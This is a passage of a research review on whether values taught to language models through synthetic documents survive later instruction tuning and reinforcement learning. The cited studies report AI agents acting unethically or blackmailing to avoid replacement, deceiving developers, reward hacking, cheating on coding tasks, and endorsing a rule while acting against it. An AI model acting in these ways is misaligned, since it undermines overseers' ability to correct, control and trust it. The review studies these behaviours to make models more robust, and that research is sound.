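Shang and colleagues tried to avoid both drawbacks by transferring SafeLM's robustness to SmolLM2. SmolLM2 generated its own responses to prompts from the safety-pretraining data, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards SafeLM's. It then went through the usual safety post-training. The maths fine-tuning raised its attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 without the transfer. Its average score on the general tests was 48.2%, while SafeLM's was 27.4%.

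SmolLM2 had already finished pretraining when this transfer began, so at least some of the protection from safety pretraining can be added later. This suggests that the content and method of the training matter as well as its timing.

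## Do values taught from documents survive instruction tuning and reinforcement learning?

Developers can teach a model values before post-training, without repeating pretraining, by giving it extra next-token training on documents about how an AI should behave. In some studies these values largely survived later training, while in others they faded after a few thousand unrelated examples. But the later training sometimes supported the values and sometimes contradicted them, so decay accounts for only part of the difference in results.

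### How training on documents works

The developer starts with a description of the intended behaviour, such as a list of principles. A language model turns it into thousands or millions of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers, emails and stories, in which an AI follows the principles or people discuss why it does. Before chat training, the developer trains the target model to predict the next token of these documents, often mixed with ordinary pretraining text.

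In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use a deliberately trivial example to show what the documents can add to fine-tuning. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. The first copy came to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Because the fine-tuning data was identical, the difference must have come from the documents.

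The method also reduced more serious misbehaviour. In staged scenarios where an AI agent can act unethically to avoid being replaced, Qwen3-32B did so 54% of the time. Training it on the documents and then fine-tuning it reduced this to 7%, compared with 14% for fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning but no documents. The fine-tuning taught the same values as the documents, so this experiment doesn't test whether those values fade under unrelated training.

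Effective documents are hard to write. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied documents that teach invented facts, and found that consistency and stating the facts directly mattered much more than realism. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes weeks of failed attempts with Gemini 3 Flash, in which the documents often damaged the model's general abilities. The first versions of the model to show any benefit could name the intended traits but did not reliably act on them.

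### Later training that includes safety data

*Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, such as whether to deceive their developers. The AIs behaved well in some sets of documents and badly in others. The paper introduced the documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage after midtraining.

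All the models then had the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table shows how often each model chose the worse of two actions when told in the prompt that it was an AI. Retention is calculated from the gap between each model and the one without added documents, before and after post-training.

| Behaviour in the documents | When added | Before post-training | After post-training | Retention |
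|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | – | 44.7% | 41.0% | – |
| Good | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 0.81 |
| Good | Midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% | 0.54 |
| Good | Extra stage | 0.9% | 14.4% | 0.61 |
| Bad | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | Reversed |
| Bad | Midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% | 0.26 |
| Bad | Extra stage | 73.5% | 47.5% | 0.23 |

The good documents kept more than half of their effect, and the late-added bad ones kept about a quarter. The exact figures depend on the prompt. Without a system prompt in the second test, the three good sets would have kept 0.61, 0.28 and 0.45 of their effect. Adding good documents throughout training gave the highest retention with either prompt, and Minder and colleagues also found that starting early produced stronger values. But the model trained this way saw about ten times as many good documents.

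This post-training was partly related to the values because it included about 150,000 safety conversations and 26,000 safety pairs, though these mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. They probably had little effect on the models' answers to the test questions, because the model without added documents improved by less than four points. Nearly all the other models moved towards that model's score, as we would expect if the taught values were fading.

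The exception was the model that saw bad behaviour throughout, which ended up better than the one without added documents. The researchers suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training.

Anthropic reported that values taught from documents lasted through reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. They also trained them on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably and explain their reasons. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail in a staged scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

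The researchers tested whether such gains last by training four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. One version received only general chat and agent training. The other three learned first from the constitution documents and then each from a different dataset, which was either the same general data, examples of harmless behaviour, or answers about the model's values. All four then received the same reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage on tests of misconduct and knowledge of the constitution, and in an automated audit of the model's behaviour.

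However, the researchers chose reinforcement learning environments that target harmlessness because these were most likely to reduce misconduct. The rewards therefore supported what the documents had taught, and even the model trained without the documents improved. The experiment shows that document training and safety training can add to each other, but it does not show that values survive unrelated reinforcement learning.

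Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, also points out that *Teaching Claude Why* did not emulate an adversarial reinforcement learning pipeline or give enough detail for others to replicate it. In a separate report on using Claude to devise alignment training, Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains from that training persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

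### Unrelated later training

*Alignment Pretraining* tested durability by training its post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of unrelated data, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept their levels of misalignment. This is good evidence of durability, with two limitations. The models had already been through about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, so the least durable part of the effect may already have gone. The values test was also multiple-choice, so the new data helped preserve the models' ability to answer in that format.

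Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the values they taught were much less durable. They taught compassion for animals to two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained one on about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as a trait that helpful and harmless AI systems naturally develop, and the other on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both on general instructions unrelated to animals.

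The researchers tested the models on 26 questions about situations that affect animals. A judge model checked each answer against up to 13 criteria, such as whether it considered harm to animals, suggested alternatives or cited evidence. The table shows the average scores.

| General instruction examples | Taught from documents | Taught from questions and answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
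| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The gap was still statistically significant after 2,500 examples but not after 5,000. It narrowed almost entirely in the first half, when the model taught from documents lost 29 points. In the second half both scores rose, and the gap closed because the other model's score rose more.

The documents may still have had an effect even though the final scores were equal, because the comparison model had also learned compassion. Measuring how much of the effect remained would require scores from a model that had not been taught compassion by either method. Some of the 29-point fall may also come from a change in style, since a shorter answer can meet fewer of the 13 criteria.

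Another experiment used a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The animal documents made the model more compassionate towards people too, although they never mentioned human welfare. This advantage over the control was still significant after instruction tuning, so at least some of what the documents taught survived.

De la Fuente and Conmy found that training a model on documents before fine-tuning can also make the fine-tuned behaviour more durable under further training on harmless data. Mixing the model's own answers to general instructions into the alignment fine-tuning helped too, but training on those answers only afterwards weakened the behaviour.

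OpenAI ran a larger test in March 2026, using documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and a model about the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025. It trained one version on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs behaved well, and another on the same number of documents in which AIs behaved badly. A third version skipped this stage. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions. This later training was unrelated to the values because the researchers left out safety training, which could have obscured the documents' effect.

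The results depended on how closely each test resembled the documents:

- On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three versions finished in the expected order, but with smaller differences than in the original study. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which the documents had not been written to cover.
- On seven chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same on five. The "good" version did better on a blackmail test, while the "bad" version did better on a test of concern for people's well-being.
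- On tests of AI agents, such as whether they secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

On every chat test, both versions with document training scored at least as well as the version without it. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, however the AI in them behaves. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, and this rise was larger than any effect of the documents.

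The small differences on the chat and agent tests may not be due to decay. Documents about fictional choices may never have changed how the model acts as an agent, so later training would have had no effect to remove. Testing every version on the same tasks before and after the reasoning training would show whether the value faded or never generalised.

### Contradicting examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed that contradicting data can easily override a motive taught from documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter favouring qualified crews that have had fewer voyages that year. Another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew.

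GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, was first trained on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. It was then trained on about 100 million tokens of general instruction data unrelated to the voyages. Finally, it learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew.

In tests on new cases where the two motives conflicted, the charter-taught model followed the charter 90% of the time, while the profit-taught model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The final examples fitted both motives, so the difference must have come from the documents and survived the general instruction tuning.

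The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter-taught model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-taught model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

The 164 examples directly taught the model to act against its original motive, so this fall is not decay. The model that kept its motive had just as much later training, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference. The other 8,028 examples favoured neither motive, which helps explain why so few contradicting examples had such a large effect.

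A simple calculation shows why the number of contradicting examples can matter more than their share of the data. Suppose the documents leave the odds at a million to one in favour of following the charter, and that a charter-follower would choose the cheaper crew in 1% of conflicting cases and a profit-seeker in 99%. Each example of the cheaper choice then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 99. Three examples bring the odds to about even, and a fourth makes profit about 96 times as likely as the charter. Neural networks do not update exactly like this.

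In conversation, the answers of the model trained on the charter still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap, where a model described Claude's beliefs differently depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

Another of Baines and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing decay. They trained models on documents about Python 4, an invented programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 1,024 examples that demonstrated only four of the eight tested rules. This did not preserve the other four, which models of every size tested used less as the fine-tuning went on. However, the experiment tested coding conventions rather than values,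 and the examples may have slightly contradicted the other four rules if they left them out where they would have applied.

Document training can sometimes limit the effect of harmful data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs behave unsafely only in a context marked by an invented token. They next trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the token, and then on risky advice given in the marked context. Outside that context, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a control model trained without the documents. The documents' effect had therefore survived 258 million tokens of ordinary chat training.

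*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent the model from becoming misaligned in other ways when it was later trained on reward hacking.

### Why do the results disagree?

The choice of test probably explains much of the difference between the results of *Alignment Pretraining* and OpenAI's experiment. Both found a remaining effect on the same multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's disappointing results came mainly from tests less similar to the documents. *Alignment Pretraining* also found that post-training removed most of the documents' effect on personality tests, but much of the effect on its main questions survived. The same model can therefore appear to have kept or lost its values after later training,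 depending on the test.

Those two studies drew on the same collection of documents, so the type of document cannot explain the difference between them. OpenAI suggests that its documents may have been too few, too late or of the wrong kind. *Alignment Pretraining* got large effects from about 500 million tokens added late, not much more than OpenAI used, though OpenAI's model may have needed more. The amount more plausibly explains the weak durability in the animal study, which used only about 5 million tokens of documents.

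The kind of document used to teach values may matter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, general stories about good AIs had much less effect than documents about specific choices. Kutasov and colleagues' stories, which described the characters' reasoning as well as their actions, did reduce blackmail, but the two studies also used different models. Baines and colleagues found that replacing demonstrations of two charter rules with descriptions of them made the model less likely to follow those rules later.

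Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of *Alignment Pretraining* because of the order of training. In their main comparison, they trained a model on the documents after it was already a chat model, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* did so before any chat training. The order cannot be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which started from the base version of Llama.

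The later training method may matter too. In that experiment, supervised fine-tuning reduced compassion, but reinforcement learning with a reward for general answer quality did not. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to preserve earlier abilities. But Baines and colleagues found the opposite when they taught the crew-assignment task to a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points if the task was taught with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 if it was taught with reinforcement learning.

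When the model did reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The reward was compatible with either motive, so it did not directly contradict the charter. Choosing the lowest price may have been an easier way to earn the reward than applying several rules.

Larger models show little sign of keeping document-taught values better than smaller ones. Baines and colleagues found that the documents had no effect on the behaviour of their smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters, so it had no taught values to retain. In their larger models, from 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters, small amounts of contradicting data weakened the taught motive at every size. O'Brien and colleagues got good results at 120 billion parameters, but these did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters from the same family, which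 they attribute to sensitivity to the training settings.
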